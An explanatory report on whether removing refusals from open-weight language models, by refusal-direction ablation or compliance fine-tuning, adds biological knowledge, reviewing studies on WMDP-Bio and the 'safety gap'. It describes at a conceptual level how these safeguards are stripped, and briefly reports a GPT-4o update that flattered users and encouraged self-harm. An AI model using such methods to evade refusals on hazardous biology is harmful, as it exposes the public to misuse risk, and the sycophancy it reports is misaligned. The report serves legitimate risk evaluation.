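# Refusal removal and biological knowledge in uncensored open-weight language models

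## What refusal removal changes and what would count as new knowledge

Refusal removal is any change to a released language model that makes it stop declining requests. Anyone can attempt it once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, because anyone who has the parameters can alter them. Biology is one of the fields where this causes the most concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, general-purpose AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Training a model to refuse is one such safeguard.

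Almost by definition, a model whose refusals have been removed will answer questions about dangerous biology that it used to decline. Whether removal also gives the model knowledge it did not already have is an empirical question. Before publishing a model, a developer can in principle measure all the existing knowledge that removal would expose, but no test of the original model would capture the risk from any knowledge that removal adds.

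### Weights, pretraining and safety training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next ones. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The open-weight model Beam has 501.3 billion weights, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

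Most of a model's core knowledge comes from *pretraining*, when the developer trains it on an enormous body of text. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence for this, and evidence that developers find the knowledge hard to remove afterwards. Pretraining gives a model biological knowledge too, unless the developer leaves biological text out.

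*Post-training* then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, and developers teach refusal at this stage. Reflection AI trained a copy of the pretrained Beam on worked examples in which the reasoning ends by declining a harmful request or answering a harmless one. It then used reinforcement learning, in which an automated judge rewarded the copy for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the copy's worked examples and 5% of its reinforcement learning. Finally, the company merged this behaviour with that of another copy trained for coding and reasoning. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and it errs in both directions. The released Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection AI's own test and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

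This procedure isn't designed to delete facts, and some evidence suggests that they stay where they were. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They swapped internal signals between true and false statements and mapped which positions in the network affected the model's verdict. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, though the internal signal associated with refusing changed. The statements were simple, such as which country a city is in, and post-training also created some new ways of representing them, so it is only a plausible guess that the result extends to specialist virology.

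An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes releasing one as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. After OpenAI updated the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped offering the files.

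Monitoring also fails with open-weight models. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can check who is asking, filter requests and ban accounts. An open-weight model runs on the user's own hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used and the user can easily switch off any filter shipped with it. This freedom has legitimate uses too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) recounts how a company used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's automated agents, because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its forensic work as an attack.

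People remove refusals from open-weight models in two main ways. *Refusal-direction ablation*, informally "abliteration", deletes the component of the model's internal signals that is associated with refusing. The other method is to train the model further on examples of compliance, which produces an *uncensored fine-tune*. Both methods are fairly common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on one model-sharing site.

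Ablation gives the model no new text, so it has no obvious way to add biological facts. Fine-tuning does give it new text, and if the examples of compliance contain correct biology, the model may learn some of it while learning to comply. In OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore treat training against refusals and training for skill in a dangerous field as separate operations. Makers of uncensored models don't have to separate the two, so a better biology score after fine-tuning could come from either.

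### Willingness, knowledge and uplift

Suppose a school has told a chemistry tutor not to discuss batteries until after the exam. When a pupil asks why a battery goes flat, the tutor declines to answer. The pupil learns nothing from the refusal about what the tutor knows.

*Willingness* is how often the tutor answers such questions. When the school lifts the ban, willingness jumps from near zero to near 100%, even if the tutor has learned nothing new. Researchers measure a language model's willingness by its compliance rate, the share of dangerous requests it answers.

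*Knowledge held* is what a tutor could already have explained before being allowed to talk. A tutor who never understood batteries will give a fluent but wrong explanation once free to talk. Models do this too, and a compliance rate alone doesn't distinguish correct answers from made-up ones.

Knowledge can also be *held but hard to bring out*. The tutor may fail to recall the name of a compound when the pupil asks for it outright, yet pick it at once from a list of four. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight models for the equivalent, using about 1,700 questions on harmless facts such as who wrote a book or which label released a record. The study scored candidate answers by the models' visible answer probabilities and by a simple classifier that used the models' internal signals and was trained on other questions. The classifier separated right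 answers from wrong ones better, by 40% on average in relative terms, though the gap ran from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A modified model may give an answer that the original never gave, but the original may already have contained the information. This complicates any claim about new knowledge.

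*Uplift* is what a person can achieve with a model's help beyond what they could achieve with textbooks, the internet and other people. A perfect explanation adds little if a textbook already contains it, and may also add little if the person's main difficulty is practical. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is based on uplift. Wallace and colleagues explain that a model reaches it only if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, towards creating known biological threats. A willing and knowledgeable model can still fall short of that threshold.

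### What would show a knowledge gain

A *knowledge gain* is correct biological information or skill that a modified model has and the original did not have in any form. A higher test score after refusal removal does not establish a knowledge gain. The invented figures below, for a test of 100 biology questions, show why.

| | Original model | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 40 | 100 |
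| Correct answers | 32 | 71 |
| Score over all 100 questions | 32% | 71% |
| Score over the questions each model answered | 80% | 71% |
| Score over the 40 questions both answered | 80% | 80% |

The model has learned nothing, but its score over all 100 questions more than doubles because it now answers 60 questions that it used to decline and gets 39 of them right. Scoring only the questions each version answered makes the model appear to lose knowledge here, because the original declined the harder questions. The most informative comparison is over the 40 questions that both versions answered, since refusals cannot explain a difference there. A higher score on those questions would be evidence that the model had gained knowledge.

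Published results contain both distortions. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one written biology test because it refused, which would look like complete ignorance to a reader who saw only the score. Reflection AI gave Beam a set of 96 advanced biology questions, and Beam refused 4.9% of the time. It scored 37.9% with refusals counted as failures and 39.8% with them excluded, which moved it from eighth to sixth among 13 models. The company cautions that when refusals are excluded, different models may be scored on different questions.

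Multiple-choice tests can avoid this problem. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compute the probability that the model's reply begins with each of the letters A to D, and take the most probable letter as its answer. This gives an answer to every question even if the model's most likely reply is a refusal, so the original and modified versions are scored on the same questions. They measure willingness separately, on open-ended harmful requests, and multiply it by accuracy to get *effective dangerous capability*. They call the increase in this figure after refusal removal the *safety gap*, which can grow even if accuracy doesn't change.

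A rise on shared questions could be due to chance rather than new knowledge. On a test of about 1,300 questions, a model's score typically has a margin of error of about two points either way, while on a test of about 100 questions the margin is nine or ten points for a score near 50%. The margin shrinks when both versions answer the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Formatting differences can also change scores. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template in the instructions, so an automatic scorer treated clear answers as missing, and the company had to strip the sign before scoring. A modification that changes how precisely a model follows instructions could therefore change its score without changing its knowledge of biology. If the questions are public, an uncensored fine-tune's further training may also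 have included them.

Better recall is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Gekhman and colleagues' results imply that higher accuracy, even on shared questions, could come from knowledge that the original model had but rarely produced. Researchers can partly check for this by testing the original more thoroughly, for instance by phrasing each question in several ways or providing answer options. They cannot rule it out entirely, so a rise in accuracy on shared questions is strong evidence of a knowledge gain but not proof. If accuracy does not rise, the result is easier to interpret, at least for the kind of knowledge the test covers.

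### What the biology tests measure

Most experiments on this subject use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Because publishing questions about the most dangerous material would help attackers, academics and technical consultants wrote questions about knowledge that precedes that material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. They also removed sensitive and export-controlled information. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%.

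Li and colleagues state that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps.

Models seldom refuse WMDP-Bio questions because the questions seem mild. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of all 1,273 questions and three other open models refused none. The benchmark is therefore well suited to isolating knowledge but nearly useless for measuring willingness to answer. The same four models scored between 78.1% and 86.4%, so an already capable model could show only a modest rise, however much it had learned.

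Another weakness of the four-option format is that models can guess some answers without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous biology, excludes every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. This removes nearly a third of the test and leaves 868 questions. The excluded questions reward skill at multiple choice as well as biology, so a model with very little relevant knowledge can score above 25% on the full test.

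The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory work. Virology experts wrote its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, again without explicitly hazardous material. In Reflection AI's version, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Guessing rarely succeeds, because even four statements allow 15 possible selections. On the 107 questions that need no image, experts scored 21.1%, Beam 52% and the best of the 13 open models 56.4%.

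Comparing these numbers before and after refusal removal requires care, because on this test Reflection AI marks a refusal as wrong, like any other reply that doesn't match the answer key. If a released model declined some of the questions, removing its refusals would raise its score without changing its knowledge of virology.

Hands-on skill is the main thing both tests leave out. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model describes in text what a person at the bench should do. Carrying out the advice takes manual technique, equipment, materials and the judgement to notice that something looks wrong. The 172 questions that require an image partly test that judgement, but Reflection AI's figures exclude them. The company states that the test does not directly assess willingness to give harmful help, success in the laboratory or improvement in a user's performance. The *International AI Safety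 Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It adds that researchers still find it difficult to judge how far material obstacles hold back people who seek such weapons.

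## Experiments that separate refusal from knowledge inside a model

Test scores show what a model does before and after refusal removal, but not why. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models to see whether the signals that produce a refusal are separate from those that produce an answer. If they are, deleting the refusal signal should make a model more willing to answer without changing its knowledge.

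### One direction behind most refusals

As a language model processes a request, each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far and passes it to the next layer. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across the list that can be stronger or weaker at any point in this process. Earlier work had linked particular directions to a text's sentiment, language or topic.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in its internal activations whose deletion removed most of these refusals.

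Strengthening the direction had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B normally lists the physical benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction strengthened, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Its weights, and so any knowledge of yoga stored in them, were the same in both cases.

On another set of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models complied with between 7.0% and 9.5% before the deletion and between 78.0% and 84.3% after it. Compliance in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model rose only from 0% to 4.4% when it ran with its default safety instructions, a block of text that precedes each conversation. Without that text, the edited model complied with 62.9%. Such instructions offer little protection in an open-weight model, because the user decides whether to include them. All these figures measure only willingness to comply,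 because a classifier judged whether each reply got past refusal and nobody checked whether the content was useful.

### Knowledge scores after the deletion

Arditi and colleagues also gave the models standard tests before and after the deletion. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people may answer by repeating popular misconceptions. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

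| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Some scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K rose and others fell, none by more than 1.5 points. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the deletion and 79.8% after. Every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the 99% confidence interval of its original score on every test.

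TruthfulQA is the exception, because all five models scored lower on it. Most of the individual drops are small enough to be chance, but chance would not usually lower all five scores. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models learn to refuse. Training in caution may therefore have helped the models avoid some false answers even when they lacked the knowledge to give true ones. An earlier study that removed refusals by fine-tuning found a similar drop. The explanation is plausible, but Arditi and colleagues did not test it, and some real loss of accuracy remains possible. The explanation also suggests that removing refusals can change a model's score on a test of a sensitive subject, such as WMDP-Bio, even if its factual knowledge stays the same.

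*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) repeated the MMLU comparison on six newer models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and added a control. The researchers deleted the refusal direction from one copy of each model and a randomly chosen direction from another, then gave every copy 1,000 questions. Deleting the refusal direction changed five of the six scores by 0.7 points or less, while Qwen3-32B fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. The random deletion changed no score by more than 0.6 points. But deleting the refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests by 10.6 to 70.3 points in all seven models for which the paper reports it.

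The drop for Qwen3-32B could be a small real loss. Added knowledge would show up as a higher score, and the largest increase, for Qwen3-8B, was seven more correct answers out of 1,000. Deleting a random direction from Gemma-3-27B also raised its score, by five answers.

Changing how developers teach refusal also seems to have little effect on general knowledge. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports negligible differences on six general tests, including MMLU, between models whose safety training contained different kinds of refusal.

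### Why a deletion has no evident way to add facts

Deleting the refusal direction adds no biological information to a model, because the edit removes the same pattern whatever the question is, and the person making it supplies no biological text. Correcting a factual error would take an edit whose effect depends on the question. If a model has wrongly learned that vitamin D prevents scurvy, the edit would have to favour vitamin C for questions about scurvy and do something different for questions about rickets. A useful amount of biology consists of thousands of such specific links between questions and answers.

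The deletion can still change answers in other ways. A model that was about to refuse can now give an answer that its remaining weights already support. Any edit to a network can also flip a few borderline answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, as the random deletions did. More worryingly, the refusal signal may interfere with recall even when the model answers, so that deleting it makes the model more accurate on sensitive subjects. A higher score would then reflect better recall rather than new knowledge, but it would still matter to anyone assessing misuse.

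This argument rests on how the edit works, so it does not extend to uncensored fine-tunes.

### Refusal has several components

Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction explains refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters on 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for hateful text. Others left out necessary information, asked for things the model could not do, or treated the model as if it had a body. Models decline all of these prompts, but for different reasons and in different words.

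Each set of prompts had its own refusal direction. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, typical pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly unrelated. Strengthening almost any of them still made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a legal warning or a short statement of confusion.

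Deleting the directions showed the differences more clearly. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the direction for any one set reversed at most 14.1% of the model's refusals of harmful requests. In Qwen-7B, the figure ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%, depending on the set. Deleting a component that the sets shared reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of these refusals in all three models. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a shared core and features specific to certain subjects or styles.

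A model that has lost one refusal component may still decline some biology requests, so a low compliance rate after an attempted removal could mean that the removal was incomplete. A more thorough removal could later raise the model's score on written biology questions and give the false impression that the model had gained knowledge.

Deleting several refusal components adds no more biological knowledge than deleting one, so the conclusion about knowledge does not depend on how many there are. Joad and colleagues do not test this directly, because their accuracy figures count appropriate refusals and appropriate compliance rather than correct facts. More extensive deletion could well do more damage. Nguyen and colleagues left Gemma-3-4B out of their compliance comparison because the edit had disrupted much of its ordinary behaviour along with its refusals.

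Researchers also disagree about where the refusal signal comes from. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer publishes copies from many stages of training. During pretraining, the model developed signals that distinguish moral from neutral text, and post-training altered them once without rebuilding them. The pretrained model had only a weak forerunner of the refusal direction (similarity 0.155). Deleting the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero on the test prompts, while the model's moral-judgement scores differed by only two points (0.73 and 0.75).

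Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pretrained models already refuse fairly often and that post-training makes them refuse more. Refusal could still be separate from what the model understands. The OLMo-3 result supports that separation, but it comes from a single-author preprint about moral judgement and might not hold for specialist biology.

### The same hazardous questions in two formats

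The experiments above used general knowledge tests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) instead tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on all 3,668 questions of WMDP, with each question in two forms. WMDP consists of WMDP-Bio and two other parts, which cover chemistry and cybersecurity.

The multiple-choice form kept the four original options. For the open-ended form, the researchers removed the options and reworded any question that depended on them, including 394 of the 1,273 in biology. To give a harmless example, "Which of the following vitamins prevents scurvy?" would become "What vitamin prevents scurvy?" Llama then wrote ten answers to each question and Qwen wrote eight, and the researchers searched these for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

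Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open-ended attempts, or about 10%. Qwen refused in 375 of 29,344, or about 1.3%. In multiple choice, the researchers took the most probable next piece of text as the model's answer and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. By that measure, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended attempts.

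The multiple-choice prompts told the models to reply with a single letter and nothing else, and this instruction largely explains the result. The researchers varied the instructions on 154 questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly in multiple choice. When the prompt included the options but didn't ask for only a letter, the probability that Llama would begin a refusal was about 50%. Adding that instruction reduced it to about 5%. Describing the task as a multiple-choice question, without asking for only a letter, had much less effect.

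The mildness of WMDP's questions only partly explains why models seldom refuse them. Models also seldom refuse multiple-choice questions closer to dangerous work. Meta built two unpublished tests around laboratory procedures for low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, and gpt-oss-120b refused only 3% to 4% of those questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. A developer could not infer from few refusals or high accuracy on such tests whether the model would answer the same questions in conversation.

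### Accuracy on questions that the models refused

If a model tended to refuse the questions it could not answer, removing its refusals would produce mostly wrong answers. Epifantsev and colleagues checked for this by grouping questions by how often each model refused them in open-ended form, then comparing multiple-choice accuracy between the groups.

Accuracy was roughly the same in each group. In several subject areas, Llama did at least as well on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused. There was no statistically significant correlation between how often a model refused a question and whether it picked the right option. The models could therefore pick correct answers to questions they refused to answer in free text.

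Failing to find a correlation is weaker evidence than showing that the groups are equal, particularly when there are few refusals. The analysis of Qwen's internal signals included only 67 refused questions, 40 of which the model had answered correctly in multiple choice. With so few questions, the analysis could miss a moderate difference in accuracy. It also used the full test, which contains questions that a model can answer from the options alone, so some of the correct choices were probably good guesses.

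### Removing the refusal direction did not change the choices

Epifantsev and colleagues also deleted the refusal direction from Llama's internal signals and retested it on the WMDP questions, which test hazardous knowledge. The probability that Llama gave to the correct letter stayed essentially the same, but it became less likely to begin a refusal when given open-ended versions of questions that it usually refused. The deletion thus made Llama more willing to answer without noticeably changing which answers it favoured.

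Deleting the refusal direction should change little in multiple choice, because the direction was barely present there to begin with. On the questions that Llama usually refused, the internal signals had a similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and only 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple choice. Harmless requests scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. The result is good evidence that the refusal direction does not carry the answers, but it cannot show whether deleting the direction improves recall when the model has to write an answer itself, where the refusal signal is active.

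The timing of the signals helps explain why they differ so much between the two formats. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 on multiple-choice questions, while the probability of beginning a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 on open-ended ones. Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter crowds out the slower process of refusing.

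To test this, they disabled ten small parts of Llama that push it towards an answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of beginning a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts in the same layers changed very little. Refusal and letter choice appear to compete, although 5% is still far below the model's refusal rate on open-ended questions.

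Qwen gave weaker results throughout. Its multiple-choice signals were also less aligned with the refusal direction than its open-ended ones, but both alignments were close to zero, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Disabling the parts of Qwen that favour an answer letter did not bring refusals back, so the causal explanation rests on Llama alone. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the study does not show that larger models behave the same way.

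### Recognising an answer and producing one

Picking a correct answer from four options is easier than writing one, since partial knowledge may be enough to rule out the alternatives. Epifantsev and colleagues scored accuracy only on multiple-choice questions. They recorded whether the open-ended replies were refusals but did not grade the others for accuracy, so the study does not show how much correct biology Llama would write once it stopped refusing.

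Meta's results give a rough idea of how large the difference can be. The four open-weight models all scored above 78% on WMDP-Bio but only 12.5% to 25.0% on BioLP-Bench, where a model must find and describe in its own words the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. Finding such a mistake is also harder than recalling a fact, so the format accounts for only part of the gap. Even among Meta's multiple-choice questions on laboratory procedures, accuracy was 69.5% to 76.5% when one option was correct and 28.7% to 42.2% when several were. Those two sets contained different questions, so this comparison is also approximate.

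Estimates of what an uncensored model can usefully explain should therefore not rely on its multiple-choice score. However, the ease of multiple choice helps in detecting a knowledge gain. The stronger candidates for new knowledge are questions that the original model gets wrong even when shown the options, and that the modified model answers correctly both with and without them.

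## Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 before and after refusal removal

The evidence that deleting the refusal direction does not change a model's choices on hazardous questions came from a single model with 8 billion parameters. In a July 2025 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters.

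### Eleven models and two sets of questions

The researchers fine-tuned each of six Llama-3 models and five Qwen-2.5 models in three ways. One used examples of compliance with harmful requests. The other two used harmless conversations, to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it for ordinary work.

They also ablated nine of the models. They could not find a suitable direction to delete in the smallest Qwen model, or make a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. In all, they compared 42 modified models with the 11 originals.

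Every model received 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons, to measure its willingness to comply. Another language model had written the requests, and a safety classifier had removed any that it rated safe. An automated judge decided whether each reply complied or refused. To measure knowledge, each model was scored on WMDP-Bio by the answer letter it gave the highest probability, so that it could be scored even on questions it would have refused to answer.

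### Compliance rose while accuracy stayed level

The table gives the results for biology as percentages. "Fine-tuned" here means trained on examples of compliance.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ablated | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Compliance, original | Compliance, ablated | Compliance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57 | 56 | 57 | 2 | 67 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66 | 66 | 67 | 3 | 85 | 70 |
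| Llama-3.1 8B | 73 | 74 | 73 | 0 | 98 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83 | 82 | 82 | 39 | 100 | 81 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82 | 82 | 82 | 18 | 99 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 85 | – | 85 | 3 | – | 80 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51 | – | 45 | 74 | – | 51 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67 | 65 | 67 | 75 | 92 | 79 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75 | 74 | 75 | 43 | 99 | 98 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81 | 81 | 82 | 20 | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84 | 84 | 84 | 21 | 98 | 92 |

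Accuracy rises with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that removing refusals did not significantly change accuracy. The effect of ablation ranged from a two-point fall to a one-point rise. The clearest example is Llama-3.1 8B, where ablation raised compliance from roughly zero to 98% but accuracy only from 73% to 74%.

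Dombrowski and colleagues summarise their compliance results by saying that the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests and the modified models with up to 95%. Only four of the 11 original models were below 5%. That figure fits most of the Llama models but none of the Qwen models, which all complied with at least 20% of requests. They name Llama-3.3 70B, at 18%, as an exception. Llama-3.1 70B complied with 39%, but they left it out of their graphs because its results overlapped with those of the newer 70B model. The 95% figure is slightly low for ablation, which brought six of the nine models to 98% or more.

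Only two of the 42 modified models scored more than one point higher than their originals on WMDP-Bio. Both were versions of the smallest Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmless conversations, and they scored 54% and 55%, compared with 51% for the original. Refusal removal cannot explain these gains, because both versions complied with fewer dangerous requests than the original. A very weak model may simply have become better at handling multiple-choice questions, but the researchers did not investigate this. Most of the larger changes were losses, with five versions dropping between three and six points.

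A small knowledge gain could still have gone undetected, because the published scores are rounded to whole points and one point on WMDP-Bio is about 13 questions.

### Fine-tuning lowered the quality of ordinary answers

A model's written answers can get worse even when its multiple-choice score doesn't fall. To check for this, Dombrowski and colleagues asked every model 100 harmless trivia questions and had a commercial language model rate the replies. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance lowered the rating of Llama-3.1 8B from 93% to 70% and that of Llama-3.3 70B from 97% to 84%. The 405-billion-parameter model lost only five percentage points, which could be chance with 100 questions. Ablation hardly affected the ratings, with the largest effect being a five-point drop for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

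Fine-tuning probably changed how the models wrote more than what they knew, since their WMDP-Bio scores barely changed. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues describe the rating as independent of truthfulness in their summary of the study, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), so the lower ratings do not mean that the fine-tuned models had forgotten facts.

The ablated and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B have almost the same accuracy, but the ablated one complies more often (98% against 73%) and writes better answers. The method of removal therefore matters to someone seeking dangerous help. An evaluator who removes refusals clumsily will also underestimate what a more skilful person could get from the same model.

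### Effective dangerous capability, with an example

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its compliance by its WMDP-Bio accuracy. The safety gap is the change in that figure after refusal removal. The most direct test would give a model realistic dangerous requests and compare its replies with experts' answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

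A hypothetical large model complies with 5% of dangerous requests when released and scores 85% on WMDP-Bio, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04. Removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, and the product becomes 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. The safety gap is the difference, 0.77. The whole rise is due to compliance, because accuracy stays at 0.85. A reader who saw only the two products could easily think that the model had learned a lot of biology.

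The raw product overstates the capability of weak models. A model that guesses at random gets 25% of WMDP-Bio right, and if it also rarely refuses, the formula gives it a capability of about 0.24. The usual correction is to subtract 0.25 from the accuracy and divide by 0.75, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The table applies this correction to three invented models.

| Model | Compliance | Accuracy | Raw product | Accuracy corrected for chance | Corrected product |
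|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, as released | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Large, refusals removed | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Small, as released | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Small, refusals removed | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Guessing, refusals removed | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The correction reduces the large model's safety gap only slightly, but it reduces the small model's by more than a quarter. The large model's gap is about one and a half times the small model's when measured by the raw product, and twice the small model's after the correction.

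The distortion also appears in the real results. The released Qwen-2.5 0.5B complies with 74% of requests and scores 51%, for a product of 0.38. The released Qwen-2.5 72B scores far higher but refuses far more requests, and its product is 0.18. Correcting for chance narrows the gap, but the smaller model still has the higher product, at 0.26 against 0.17.

Even the corrected figure may overstate what small models know, because it assumes that a model picks evenly among the four options when it doesn't know the answer. *Deep Ignorance* excludes 405 questions as answerable from the options alone. A model that got all of those right and guessed at the rest would score about 49% without knowing any relevant biology, close to the smallest Qwen model's 51%. A model that small may not be able to use every such shortcut, so its score doesn't show how much biology it knows.

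### Why the gap widens with size

Dombrowski and colleagues find that the safety gap widens as models get larger, even though refusal removal adds no knowledge to any of them. Larger models learn more during pretraining, so their replies are more likely to be correct once their refusals are removed. The same increase in compliance therefore exposes more knowledge in a larger model.

The effective dangerous capability of the ablated Llama models rises with size, from 0.38 at 1 billion parameters to 0.56 at 3 billion, 0.73 at 8 billion and 0.81 for Llama-3.3 70B. Greater knowledge explains only part of this increase. The ablated 1-billion-parameter model still failed to comply with a third of the requests, while the 8-billion-parameter model complied with nearly all of them. Higher accuracy accounts for between a third and a half of the increase between those two models, depending on which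 factor one changes first, and higher compliance accounts for the rest.

In the Qwen family, the safety gap widens with model size largely because the larger released models refuse more. Qwen-2.5 1.5B complied with 75% of requests as released, so ablation could add little. Its gap is 0.10, compared with 0.65 for Qwen-2.5 72B. From the smaller model to the larger, effective dangerous capability after ablation rises by about 0.23, while the same measure before ablation falls by 0.33. That fall reflects the larger model's better refusal and accounts for more than half of the widening.

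A wide safety gap is a poor sign of how dangerous a modified model is. Effective dangerous capability after refusal removal is more useful for judging misuse. After ablation, Llama-3.1 70B scores higher on this measure than Llama-3.1 8B (0.82 against 0.73), but its safety gap is smaller (0.50 against 0.73) because the original model already complied with 39% of the requests. The trend with model size is real but uneven for this reason. The smallest Qwen model even has a negative gap after fine-tuning on examples of compliance, because both its compliance and its accuracy fell.

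Many newer open-weight models, like the small Qwen originals, refuse little to begin with. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 high-risk biology requests that models should not answer for a general user. Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. A model like DeepSeek-V3.1 would have a tiny safety gap, but only because the original already refuses so few requests, so the small gap should not reassure its developer.

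Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that developers who test an open-weight model only with its refusals intact underestimate the risk of releasing it. Their results support this particularly for the Llama models. The released 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models both have an effective dangerous capability close to zero, although they score 73% and 85% on WMDP-Bio.

### Weaknesses of the measure

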